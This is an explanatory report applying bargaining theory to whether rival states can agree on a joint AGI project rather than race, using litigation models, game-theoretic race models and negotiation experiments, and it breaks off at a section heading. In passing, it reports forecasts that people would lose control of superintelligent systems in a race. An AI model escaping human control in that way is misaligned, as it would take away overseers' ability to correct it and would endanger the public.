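# Bargaining failure when states disagree about the size and timing of AGI gains

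## What states would be bargaining over

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies in the United States and elsewhere are trying to build one, and governments increasingly treat the effort as a matter of national power. A government that wants the benefits can back its own developers and try to build AGI first, or it can agree with other governments to develop it together and divide the gains. Bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties reach or fail to reach agreements, helps explain when joint development is possible. If each government expects to do very well alone, there may be no division that satisfies them all.

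Definitions of AGI vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the editors found that most contributors had in mind a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with some autonomy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. A government using a loose definition could announce AGI years before one using a strict definition, and a contract that pays out "when AGI arrives" would pay on different dates under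 the two.

### What a joint project would divide

In a joint project, states develop AGI together and divide its gains. The United States and China have so far got no further towards one than agreeing to hold talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The talks are to cover shared testing methods and an alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents have also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, but neither this agreement nor the one to hold talks divides any gains from AGI.

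The terms of Intelsat give an idea of what a division would contain. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up the organisation in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) sets out these terms, and a 2026 note from the same research organisation adapts them into a draft treaty for AGI.

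| What members divide | Intelsat, 1964 agreements | Forethought's AGI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | By use of the system: 60.1% for the US at first, never below 50.5%; important decisions needed some allied votes too | By equity: 52% for the US; major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members |
| Revenue | Returns on the capital each member invested | Profit in proportion to investment, with 10% of equity reserved for countries that keep to the rules |
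| Access | Satellite service, and free use of inventions and technical data | The right to buy advanced chips; cheap, restricted use of the models for rule-keeping outsiders |
| Physical control | A US company, COMSAT, managed the system | Half the data centres on US soil, with kill switches for every founding member |

Forethought offers these numbers to make the idea concrete and expects the specifics to be wrong. The proposal also starts from a coalition of democracies, with China invited to join later. Still, the proposal shows how many separate things "gains" covers.

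Some gains from AGI are easier to share than others. States can divide revenue in any proportion they like, and access almost as freely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership among allies and treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for states to take part. Control is harder to divide, because whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can run it. Forethought would therefore encrypt the weights and give each founding member only a part. Military advantage can hardly be shared at all, since one state's advantage over another is the other's disadvantage. States can trade restraint instead, so the draft treaty includes a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

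### What each state would do without a deal

Without an agreement, each state continues developing AGI on its own. In the United States, regulated private companies or a government programme could do this work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

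Abraham and colleagues model such a race between two countries, each choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some precautions. Exactly one country gets AGI first and earns the larger payoff. The other earns a smaller payoff because it can adopt the technology later. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, which represents misuse, loss of control over the system or conflict between great powers. Thomas Larsen and colleagues are more pessimistic about that cost in AI 2040's *Plan A*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project. They do not expect people to keep effective control of superintelligent systems if the race continues, and they doubt that the winner would have much of a lead.

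### The vocabulary, with two litigants

*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) introduces the theory with two litigants who can settle or go to court. The same case, with invented round figures, provides most of the terms needed for the rest of the subject.

A homeowner sues a builder for $100,000 over a collapsed roof. A trial would cost each side $10,000 in fees, whoever wins, and both sides think they are equally likely to win. If they go to trial, the homeowner can expect to receive $50,000 on average, or $40,000 after fees. The builder can expect to lose $60,000, including fees. Each of these expected outcomes is a disagreement payoff, meaning what a party expects if there is no agreement. Any settlement between $40,000 and $60,000 leaves both better off than a trial, and that range is the contract zone. Its width, $20,000, is the surplus, the total amount the two gain by agreeing,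 which here comes entirely from avoiding trial fees.

If the homeowner now thinks the chance of winning is 70%, while the builder thinks the builder's own chance is 60%, the two estimates add up to 130%. They cannot both be right, and the excess 30 percentage points is their optimism. The homeowner will accept no less than $60,000 and the builder will pay no more than $50,000, so the contract zone is empty even though a trial would cost $20,000 in fees.

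The two sides can disagree even if neither is hiding anything and both have read the same engineer's report. The homeowner's lawyer started from the view that courts usually side with homeowners, the builder's lawyer started from the opposite view, and the report did not resolve their disagreement. A party's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence, and here the two priors differ.

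If the trial is two years away, $100,000 won then is worth less than $100,000 today, because money in hand can earn a return. At 5% a year, its present value, or what it is worth today, is about $91,000. Suppose the builder also cares a great deal about keeping the dispute quiet. Secrecy cannot be divided, but the builder can pay the homeowner more in exchange for it. A transfer like this, which makes an otherwise lopsided deal acceptable, is called a side payment.

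Delay in settling such disputes can be expensive. Yildiz mentions Princeton University, which spent more than $40 million on its legal defence against the Robertson family before the two settled in 2008. The case does not by itself prove that optimism caused the delay, since parties can also hold out because they are bluffing.

### Why failure to agree needs explaining

War is costly for both sides, and both know this before they start. Fearon (1995) therefore argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation of war has to show what prevented a bargain that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Showing that a government expected the benefits of fighting to exceed the costs is not enough, because both sides could have avoided those costs by agreeing at the outset to the result that the war eventually produced.

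An AGI race has a similar structure. Two states that race pay twice for much of the same research and may skimp on safety to save time. If a joint project avoids these losses, there is more to divide, and some division should leave each state with more than it could expect from racing. But a joint project may have losses of its own. Forethought worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a national one, so that it might fall behind outside competitors, and that more participants would make its secrets harder to guard. If these losses outweigh those of a race, there is no surplus to divide, and it is easy to explain why a state would refuse to join. Refusal is puzzling when a joint project would produce a surplus, which is presumably common if racing is nearly as dangerous as its critics believe.

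There are four main candidates for an explanation:

- The states hold different beliefs about how things would go without a deal.
- One state has private information, about its capabilities for instance, and a motive to misrepresent it.
- One state cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later have the power and the motive to break, which is a commitment problem.
- The prize is indivisible, so that no share of it lies between all and nothing.

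This report focuses on different beliefs and discusses the other three explanations where they interact with those beliefs. Indivisibility looks the weakest of the four. Fearon accepted it as logically possible but pointed out that states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to other issues. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that acceptable bargains exist even when the prize cannot be divided.

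Fearon would not have listed different beliefs separately, because in his account rational leaders disagree about their relative power only when some of them know things the others do not. Yildiz allows parties with the same information to assign different probabilities to the same event. Whether governments with large intelligence services can keep disagreeing in this way is disputed. This matters because talking and sharing evidence may fix a lack of information but may do little for two parties who read the same evidence differently.

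In models of the AGI race, cooperation can break down even when countries agree about the facts. In the single-round game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a large enough reward for coming first makes each country better off accelerating regardless of what the other does, although both would do better if neither accelerated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. In both games the countries would sign a binding agreement if they could, but they have no way to commit to one. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the benefits and risks alike. They leave "differing perceptions" to future work, as a separate extension from the case where one country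 lacks information that the other has.

### Three questions on which states may differ

A state's expectations about life without a deal rest on its answers to three questions.

1. Who would win a race? Each state attaches some probability to getting AGI first. This is the nearest thing to the litigants' forecasts of the verdict, and it is where optimism in the strict sense applies. If one state gives itself a 70% chance and its only rival gives itself 50%, their optimism is 20 percentage points.
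2. How large are the gains? A state may expect AGI to matter about as much as electricity did, or expect an economy that doubles every year; Forethought considers both as views that American leaders might come to hold. The military part is just as contested. Abraham and colleagues count military advantage among the plausible rewards of coming first. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon replies, in effect, that even massive economic growth from AGI would give a state no meaningful military advantage over a rival with secure nuclear forces.
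3. When do the gains arrive? Larsen and colleagues, in AI 2040, think AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, which is already a wide range. Discounting turns differences in dates into differences in value. At 5% a year, a gain of 100 that arrives in five years has a present value of about 78, and the same gain in twenty years is worth about 38.

The three answers can be combined into one number, the present value of racing, which is often enough for a model. Abraham and colleagues do this with the reward for coming first, which they define as already discounted and adjusted for uncertainty. But a single number hides differences that matter when states draft a contract. At a 5% discount rate, a gain of 100 in five years has the same present value as a gain of about 208 in twenty years. Two states that expected these respective gains would value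 winning equally. They would judge a payment due in year ten very differently, because only the first would expect the gains meant to fund it to have arrived by then.

Two hypothetical states can illustrate the disagreement. State A expects AGI early and expects large gains from it, while State B expects it later and expects smaller gains. Each could develop AGI alone, and both have read the same published evidence. In the cases where bargaining runs into trouble, each state rates its own chance of winning higher than the other state rates it. Neither represents the United States or China, whose officials hold more mixed views.

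Bargaining depends on what A and B believe, even if one of them is badly wrong. Karl Mueller makes the same point about military stability in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, where he argues that it depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, whatever it can actually do. If an equal split is proposed, A will ask for more than half because it expects to make large gains soon on its own. B does not think A has a lead, so it sees no reason to give A more.

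## How beliefs about odds, size and dates can rule out every split

A and B can still agree if their demands add up to no more than there is to divide. Economists studying lawsuits first worked out when that happens. Yildiz traces the standard model to Landes (1971), Posner (1972) and Shavell (1982), among others.

A plaintiff and a defendant are bargaining over a judgment, J, which the defendant will have to pay if the court finds for the plaintiff. The plaintiff thinks this will happen with probability p₁, and the defendant thinks it will happen with probability p₂. (Both are chances of the same event, a win for the plaintiff.) A trial costs the plaintiff c₁ and the defendant c₂, whoever wins. The plaintiff therefore expects p₁J − c₁ from going to court and will not settle for less. The defendant expects to lose p₂J + c₂ and will not pay more. No settlement exists when the plaintiff's minimum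 is higher than the defendant's maximum, which happens when

p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J

The left-hand side is the parties' optimism, and the right-hand side is the cost of a trial as a fraction of the money at stake. For the homeowner and the builder, p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.4 (the builder sees a 60% chance of winning, which leaves the homeowner 40%). Their optimism of 0.3 is greater than the relative cost of 0.2, so they go to court.

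Like Fearon's warring states, the litigants could have saved the costs of going to court by agreeing on the eventual result at the outset. Yet Yildiz points out that going to court is efficient by the parties' own beliefs, since no settlement would leave both expecting to do better. An outsider can see that at least one of them must be mistaken, but may not know which.

### From a lawsuit to a race

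The same reasoning carries over to a race for AGI in which the winner takes everything, with two changes. Each state now has a chance of its own of coming first, pA or pB, so their optimism is pA + pB − 1. Each state also has its own opinion of what the prize is worth. If a state expects gains of V to arrive in T years, and discounts the future at a rate r, the present value it puts on winning is

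W = V·e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. (This formula discounts continuously, so it gives slightly lower values than discounting once a year.) Racing costs the state c, measured in today's value. The extension to AGI and all the figures that go with it are illustrations built on the litigation model, and they start from a generous assumption: a joint project would deliver the same gains on the same date as a race, without the costs of racing.

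A state that races expects pW − c. A proportional split would give it a fixed percentage of whatever the gains turn out to be, and a share s is worth sW to it. It will therefore refuse any share smaller than p − c/W. The two minimum shares add up to more than 100%, and no proportional split exists, when

pA + pB − 1 > cA/WA + cB/WB

Suppose both states value the prize at 100, A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and racing would cost each of them 10. A demands at least 60 and B at least 50. Together they demand 110, so no split works. If racing would instead cost each of them 20, A demands 50 and B demands 40, which leaves 10 to share. A joint project could then lose up to a tenth of the prize through bureaucracy or leaks and still be worth joining.

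The cost of racing includes its dangers, so evidence that a race is dangerous can make an agreement possible even if neither state changes its mind about who would win. But each state has to believe the evidence, because c is the cost that the state expects. A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated will keep demanding a large share.

In this model, a big lead doesn't prevent a deal if both states recognise it. If A puts its chance at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.1, their optimism is zero, and any cost of racing leaves room for a deal. A would take most of the gains, but B would expect even less from racing. A deal is harder to reach when each state thinks it is ahead or will catch up.

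### Disagreement about dates

At a discount rate of 5%, a prize of 100 is worth 86 today to a state that expects it in three years and 37 to a state that expects it in twenty.

This gap can make a proportional split easier. With the odds still at 0.7 and 0.6 and the costs at 10 each, the two states' minimum shares add up to about 107% if both expect AGI in three years, so no split works. If B instead expects it in twenty years, B will accept about 33% and the total falls to 91%, so a split is possible. B accepts less because spending 10 today on a race seems less worthwhile when the prize is twenty years away.

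A long wait makes states more willing to share only if they bear the costs of racing now and collect the gains later. If the main cost is instead a catastrophe that would come with AGI, discounting shrinks the catastrophe and the prize by the same proportion. The ratio c/W is then the same whatever date a state expects, so the condition doesn't depend on dates.

### Disagreement about size

Like timing, size enters the condition through W, so it also changes how large the costs of racing are relative to the prize. If both states value the prize at 50, with the same odds and with costs of 10, A requires 50% and B requires 40%. The shares sum to 0.9, so a split is possible. If A comes to value the prize at 200, its cost of racing falls from 20% to 5% of the prize's value, and it requires 65%. The shares now sum to 1.05, so no proportional split is possible.

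Yet both states would prefer to racing a deal in which A takes the whole prize and pays B in cash now. B expects 20 from racing (a 0.6 chance of 50, minus 10), so it would drop out for any payment above 20. A expects 130 from racing and 200 from having the prize to itself, so it would pay up to 70. The table shows what happens as A's valuation rises while B's stays at 50.

| Value A puts on the prize | Sum of minimum shares | Prices at which A could buy B out |
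|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 20 to 25 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 20 to 40 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 20 to 70 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 20 to 130 |

As the two states disagree more about size, a proportional split becomes less likely and a buyout more likely. A percentage of the gains is a poor way to pay B, because B thinks the gains will be small, whereas cash is worth the same to both states. A buyout works when the buyer values the seller's place more than the seller does. Only A can be the buyer here, because A would want at least 130 to give up its own place and B would pay no more than 30.

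A fixed buyout doesn't help two states that disagree only about their odds. Suppose both value the prize at 100 and face costs of 10, but A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. B then wants at least 50 to stay out, and A will pay no more than 40. A payment that depends on which state turns out to be right might help them, as a bet would.

If A pays B to leave the race, B might take the money and carry on in secret. B might also worry about living beside a rival that has AGI when it does not. Suppose B thinks the lost security would do it 30 of harm if A won. Racing gives B a 0.6 chance of avoiding that harm, and selling its place gives it none, so the lowest price B would accept rises by 18, to 38. If the harm were 100, the price would be 80, and A would refuse. A state that expects little benefit from AGI will probably also expect little danger from it, which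 keeps the price down. But a government could easily doubt the economic forecasts and take the military ones seriously, which would make it expensive to buy out.

Disagreement about size also makes it hard to raise money for a joint project. Suppose B values the prize at only 20 and A offers it 40% of the gains in return for an up-front contribution of 15. That share is worth only 8 to B, so it refuses. Since racing is still worth 2 to B, B would contribute at most 6. A could cover the difference, but under rules like Intelsat's, where members' returns follow the capital they put in, a sceptical state would buy a small stake, which it might later regret, and the believers would own most of the project.

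### When the winner takes everything

In all these examples the loser of the race gets nothing, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) studies its effect in lawsuits. The paper starts from the puzzle that about 40% of disputed wills need a court to resolve them, compared with fewer than 8% of other civil cases (the 40% figure comes from the records of a single American county). An American judge can only uphold or strike down a disputed will or gift, but can choose how much to award in most other cases.

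In the paper's model, the judge estimates how likely it is that the plaintiff's claim is valid. Under winner-take-all, the plaintiff gets the whole sum if that likelihood is above one half and nothing otherwise. Under judicial discretion, the plaintiff gets a fraction of the sum equal to the likelihood. Suppose each litigant thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge will lean their way. Under winner-take-all, each expects to end up with 60% of the sum. Under discretion, in the paper's example, each expects only 55%, because many of the verdicts they hope for would be narrow. Settlement is therefore possible only if their combined trial costs are at least 20% of the stakes under winner-take-all, or 10% under discretion.

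Andreoni and Madoff prove that this holds for a wide class of optimistic beliefs. When a litigant moves some probability from losing verdicts to winning ones, the expected award under winner-take-all rises by that probability times the whole sum. Under discretion, it rises by that probability times the difference between the two awards, which is never more than the whole sum.

They also ran an experiment in which 80 students at the University of Wisconsin negotiated in pairs, playing a son and daughter dividing $400,000 of their dead mother's estate. The pairs had 15 minutes in an online chatroom. Those who failed to agree went to "court", where each paid $10,000 in fees and received what a real judge had decided after reading the case. Half the pairs settled when the judge had discretion, against a quarter under winner-take-all, although the students were about equally overconfident under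 both rules. The raw difference is uncertain because there were only 20 pairs under each rule. The simplest regression in the paper puts it at 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 15. The estimates rise to between 28 and 47 points, and become more certain, when the regressions account for how far apart each pair's opinions were.

For AGI, the states' beliefs about the technology take the place of the legal rule. A government that expects AGI to give a decisive lead, letting whoever gets it first dictate terms to everyone else, thinks it is in a winner-take-all race. A government that expects the gains to follow each state's relative standing, so that a narrow lead brings a narrow advantage, thinks it faces something more like a court with discretion. Suppose each of two states puts its chance of finishing ahead at 0.6, values the total gains at 100 and expects racing to reduce its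 gains by 8. If both expect a decisive lead, each demands 52, and no split of 100 can satisfy them. If both expect the gains to follow standing, with beliefs spread as in Andreoni and Madoff's example, each demands 47, and a split can easily satisfy both.

A consolation prize has a similar effect. If the winner gets 80 and the loser gets 20, A and B, with their earlier odds of 0.7 and 0.6 and costs of 10 each, demand 52 and 46. These demands total 98, so a split of the 100 is possible, whereas with an all-or-nothing prize they totaled 110. The states' optimism affects their demands only through the difference between first and second place, here 60. An argument that second place would be tolerable, such as Fearon's point about secure nuclear forces, therefore also bears on whether a joint project is possible. However, a winner-take-all race is a bigger gamble, and a cautious government might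 accept a smaller share to avoid it. Andreoni and Madoff acknowledge that risk aversion works against their result, though it did not stop disputed wills from reaching court so often.

### Choosing how fast to race

So far the states have been choosing between a binding agreement and a race. In the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, two countries choose how fast to race, with nothing to bind them. At equal speed, each has a 50% chance of getting AGI first. If one accelerates alone, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. Writing c for the shared cost if either accelerates, and G₁ and G₂ for the payoffs to the first and second country, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

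(0.5 − x)(G₁ − G₂) > c

With payoffs of 80 and 20 again and x at 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 12. If the shared cost is 8, both countries accelerate and each ends up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 16, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once a rival has accelerated, the danger exists anyway and holding back would only reduce a country's chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues call this case a coordination game. In it, each country mainly needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

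Their framework can be extended to countries whose beliefs differ. Suppose State A puts the shared cost at 8 and State B puts it at 16. A accelerates whatever B does. B would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict that A will accelerate, so it does too. A low estimate by one state is therefore enough to start the race, however high the other's estimate is.

Confidence about winning makes a state harder to satisfy in negotiations over a joint project, but it may also make the state more willing to go slowly, at least until its rival speeds up. A state that gives itself a 90% chance of winning demands nearly everything when bargaining over shares. Its choice of pace, however, depends on how much accelerating would improve that chance. It can gain at most 10 points, worth 6 in this example, which is less than the shared cost of 8, so it has no reason to accelerate first.

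Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose over many rounds, with some probability, h, that AGI arrives in each one. (They work with the probability that it does not arrive.) Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns on their investment in AI: R if both are cautious, and R′ for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual caution is stable when

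[h / (1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(G₁ − G₂) − c] < R − R′

With the earlier numbers and a shared cost of 8, the second bracket is 12 − 8 = 4. If caution earns 1 more per round than accelerating alone, restraint is the better choice as long as h is below 20%. State A expects AGI early and puts h at 25%, so it will accelerate to get the prize. State B puts h at 5% and would rather collect the ordinary returns. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

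The opposite can also happen in their model if the shared cost rises to 16, which makes the second bracket −4, and accelerating alone now earns 1 more per round than caution. State A, at 25%, holds back because it expects the catastrophe soon. State B, at 5%, thinks the danger is remote and accelerates for the ordinary returns. A belief that AGI is close makes a state reckless if it thinks the prize outweighs the danger, and careful if it thinks the reverse. Persuading a sceptical government that AGI is near could therefore backfire unless that government also believes haste is dangerous.

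States can also threaten to punish each other. In another version of the model, both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This threat works well if AGI is unlikely in any single round, because a state that cheats can expect many rounds of punishment. It does little to deter a state that expects AGI almost at once, since the race might end before the punishment begins. A and B could therefore accept the same arrangement but disagree completely about whether it would restrain A.

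Abraham and colleagues recommend that the United States and China share information and verify each other's commitments. That should help in a coordination game, where each country needs to know that the other is holding back. It helps less when they disagree about the size of the danger, because inspectors can show B how fast A is moving without changing A's view of the risk. More recent models by Root add "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce and the option of a pre-emptive strike on a rival, both of which make competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible again when the models include shared risks that build up over time, though presumably both states would have to take those risks seriously.

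### What happens when people bargain over the same facts

All of this depends on the parties being optimistic. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether people form such optimistic expectations and whether these stop them from settling.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a bargaining experiment. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000. Two students, one on each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both know they have read the same pages. A Texas judge has already set the award at $30,560, but the students do not know the figure. Before negotiating, each student guesses the award and earns a small bonus for a guess within $5,000 of it. They then have 30 minutes to settle, divided into six rounds, and each pays $5,000 in imaginary legal fees each time they start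 another round without a deal. If they never settle, the judge's award applies. Every $10,000 in the case is worth $1 in real money.

In a 1995 version, some students learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) report in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* that students failed to settle more often when they knew their roles from the start. They repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis allowed for differences in what the two sides believed. So the differing beliefs probably caused the failures, rather than a general combativeness that comes with being a plaintiff or a defendant.

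In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students. The plaintiff's guess at the award exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. The researchers asked half of the students, chosen at random, to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

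| | Ordinary instructions | After listing own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Because students were randomly assigned to make the list, the comparison is stronger evidence that optimism blocks agreement than a correlation would be. It is not conclusive, however. Babcock and colleagues raise the possibility that students asked to think about their weaknesses also guessed that the researchers wanted them to compromise.

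The results fit the static formula only loosely. By Autor's account of the rules, a pair that never settled paid a total of $50,000 in fees, $25,000 each. That is more than the $41,800 by which the average failing pair's guesses differed, so at the beginning there was room for a deal. By the last round the students had already paid the fees, so settling would save them nothing further, and even a small difference of opinion was enough to prevent agreement. The formula treats bargaining as a single decision, so it cannot explain why they didn't settle earlier, which depends on what each side expected to gain by waiting.

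These were students playing for a few dollars, and they differ from governments in many ways, but professionals seem to show the same bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews these experiments along with a study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, which also found self-serving judgments of fairness. As Autor points out, that study was a survey, so some of the answers may have been tactical. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which suggests that giving both sides more evidence might not bring them closer to agreement.

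Warning people about the bias did not help either. Babcock and colleagues report that negotiators who knew about it expected their opponents to have it but thought they were exempt themselves. Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked better, and a government could try this with little effort by asking its negotiators to write down how their state might lose the race. It is unclear whether the effect would last after a briefing from the people who run the national AGI programme.

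### Why optimism is not a full explanation

Evidence from arbitration suggests that optimism alone cannot explain why bargaining fails. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any terms. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Parties settle more often under final-offer arbitration, both in laboratories and in real disputes. Optimistic parties should settle less often under it, because it looks like winner-take-all. Yildiz reports that Farber and Bazerman (1989) argued that optimism alone cannot account for this pattern.

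Andreoni and Madoff offer an explanation based on their earlier work. In final-offer arbitration, the parties choose the two possible outcomes themselves. A union that demands a 20% pay rise makes the arbitrator more likely to pick the employer's offer, so it has reason to ask for less. The employer has the same reason to offer more, and the two may end up close enough to settle. Strong optimism can still make the procedure fail, as Andreoni and Madoff note, but weaker optimism may not.

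An AGI race gives states no such reason to be moderate. A cannot improve its chance of building AGI first by asking for a smaller share of the gains, so the race is closer to a contested will than to final-offer arbitration. States could try to create the incentive by agreeing that an outside panel would choose between their two proposed divisions if talks stalled. This would work only if the state whose proposal lost preferred accepting the panel's choice to racing. The arbitration evidence also suggests that the same parties, with the same beliefs, may settle under one procedure and not under another, so beliefs alone may not explain why talks fail.

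Yildiz explains that risk aversion lowers what a party expects from an uncertain trial and so makes settlement more likely. An appetite for risk would do the reverse, as optimism does. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that the smallest settlement a bargainer will accept does not show whether the bargainer is optimistic or likes risk. Suppose State B values the prize at 100, expects racing to cost 10 and refuses any share below 50%. B may be indifferent to risk and put its chance of winning at 0.6. Or it may put its chance at 0.5, accurately, and like the gamble. Better evidence about the race might change B's mind in the first case but not in the second. To tell the two apart, A would need to know what odds B's officials privately believe, as well as which offers they turn down.

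## Whether well-informed states can go on disagreeing

A well-known argument in economics implies that two states should stop disagreeing once each learns what odds the other's officials privately believe. If the argument is right, governments could correct their optimism by sharing their private estimates, and optimism would be a poor explanation for the failure of talks over a joint project.

The argument starts from a theorem by Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It concerns two people who each give a probability to the same event, and it has three premises:

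- The two have a common prior, so they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- Each revises those probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, using Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

If all three premises hold, the two current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

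In a hypothetical example, states A and B both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new training method will lead to AGI. Each secretly runs a separate test of this that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A's test goes well, so A raises its estimate to 80%. B's test goes badly, so B lowers its estimate to 20%. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out how the other's test went. The two results cancel out, so both states return to 50%. They reach agreement without showing each other any data.

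This would not work if B suspected A of lying, because A's real estimate would then not be common knowledge and B would have no reason to revise its own. It would also fail if the two states meant different things by "AGI", since the theorem covers only estimates of the same event. Some of the disagreement between governments may come from differing definitions, and a shared definition would remove that part.

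Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied similar reasoning to trade. As Yildiz summarises their no-trade theorem, rational traders with a common prior who have already made every trade they want will not trade again just because they receive new private information. Nor will they bet against each other. If A offers B a bet that AGI will arrive by 2035, B should wonder what A has seen in its laboratories, and the more eager A is, the worse the bet looks. This is a problem for any contract that works like a bet, because if A and B disagree only because each has private evidence, offering the contract could remove the disagreement that made it attractive.

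### Why states keep evidence to themselves

Fearon considered three reasons why two governments might both expect to win a war. Emotion might mislead their leaders, for instance into believing that their own soldiers are braver. Their analysts might interpret a complicated situation differently. Or one government might have private information, such as a secret plan. Fearon thought that only private information was a fully rational reason. He based this on the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Fearon found it "entirely plausible" that analysts with identical information would disagree, but he attributed this to bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to work through a hard problem.

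Private information alone does not explain a war, because the two governments could share it. Each should realise that its own estimate leaves out what the other side knows. Fearon argues that pooling the evidence would produce a single estimate and reveal deals that both prefer to fighting. Governments fail to pool it because each has reasons to mislead. A government may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare. Since weak and strong governments alike gain by sounding strong, the other side learns nothing from a statement that either kind could make without risk or sacrifice.

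Fearon's example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, while Russia badly underrated that army. Most historians think Japan was willing to compromise, but in Fearon's account it was unthinkable for Japan to correct Russia's mistake by revealing what it knew.

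A state with a secret lead in AGI would be in a similar position, since describing the method behind the lead would both prove it and end it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence. It concludes that private information and, even more so, commitment problems could lead to a pre-emptive war before either state builds it.

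### Why a rival's confidence is bad news

States that hide their evidence may still stop disagreeing, because a state's behaviour reveals some of what it knows. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

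Alice rolls a four, which is more likely to win than to lose against a random roll. But Bob will weigh his own odds in the same way and refuse to play with a three or less. If he agrees to play, he has at least a four, so Alice can at best tie and should refuse. Bob should refuse with a four for the same reason. If neither plays with a four, a five can at best tie, so both should refuse with a five too. Two sixes would tie and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so nobody ever plays.

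If secret reports on each country's troops take the place of the dice, the same reasoning seems to rule out a war that both sides expect to win. Fey and Ramsay prove that it does in a class of games with these features:

- War costs both sides something, and it happens only if both choose to stand firm.
- Either side can have a negotiated settlement instead, whatever the other does.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, but not on how anyone behaved during the crisis.
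- The two sides have a common prior and reason correctly, and both know when war is about to happen.

The proof is short. Take all the situations in which the two countries would fight. Let p₁ and p₂ be their average chances of winning across those situations, r₁ and r₂ their average shares under a settlement, and c₁ and c₂ their average costs of war. Country 1 fights only if p₁ − c₁ is at least r₁, and country 2 only if p₂ − c₂ is at least r₂. Adding the two conditions gives

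p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂

One country or the other must win, so the chances on the left add up to 1. The shares also add up to 1, so the condition could hold only if war cost nothing. This argument depends on the common prior, which makes both countries average over the situations with the same weights. Without it, p₁ + p₂ could be more than 1.

A race for AGI does not fit this class of games well, because a joint project needs both states to agree. A state that prefers to race can refuse, and its rival cannot impose the project by choosing to negotiate.

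### When one side can walk away

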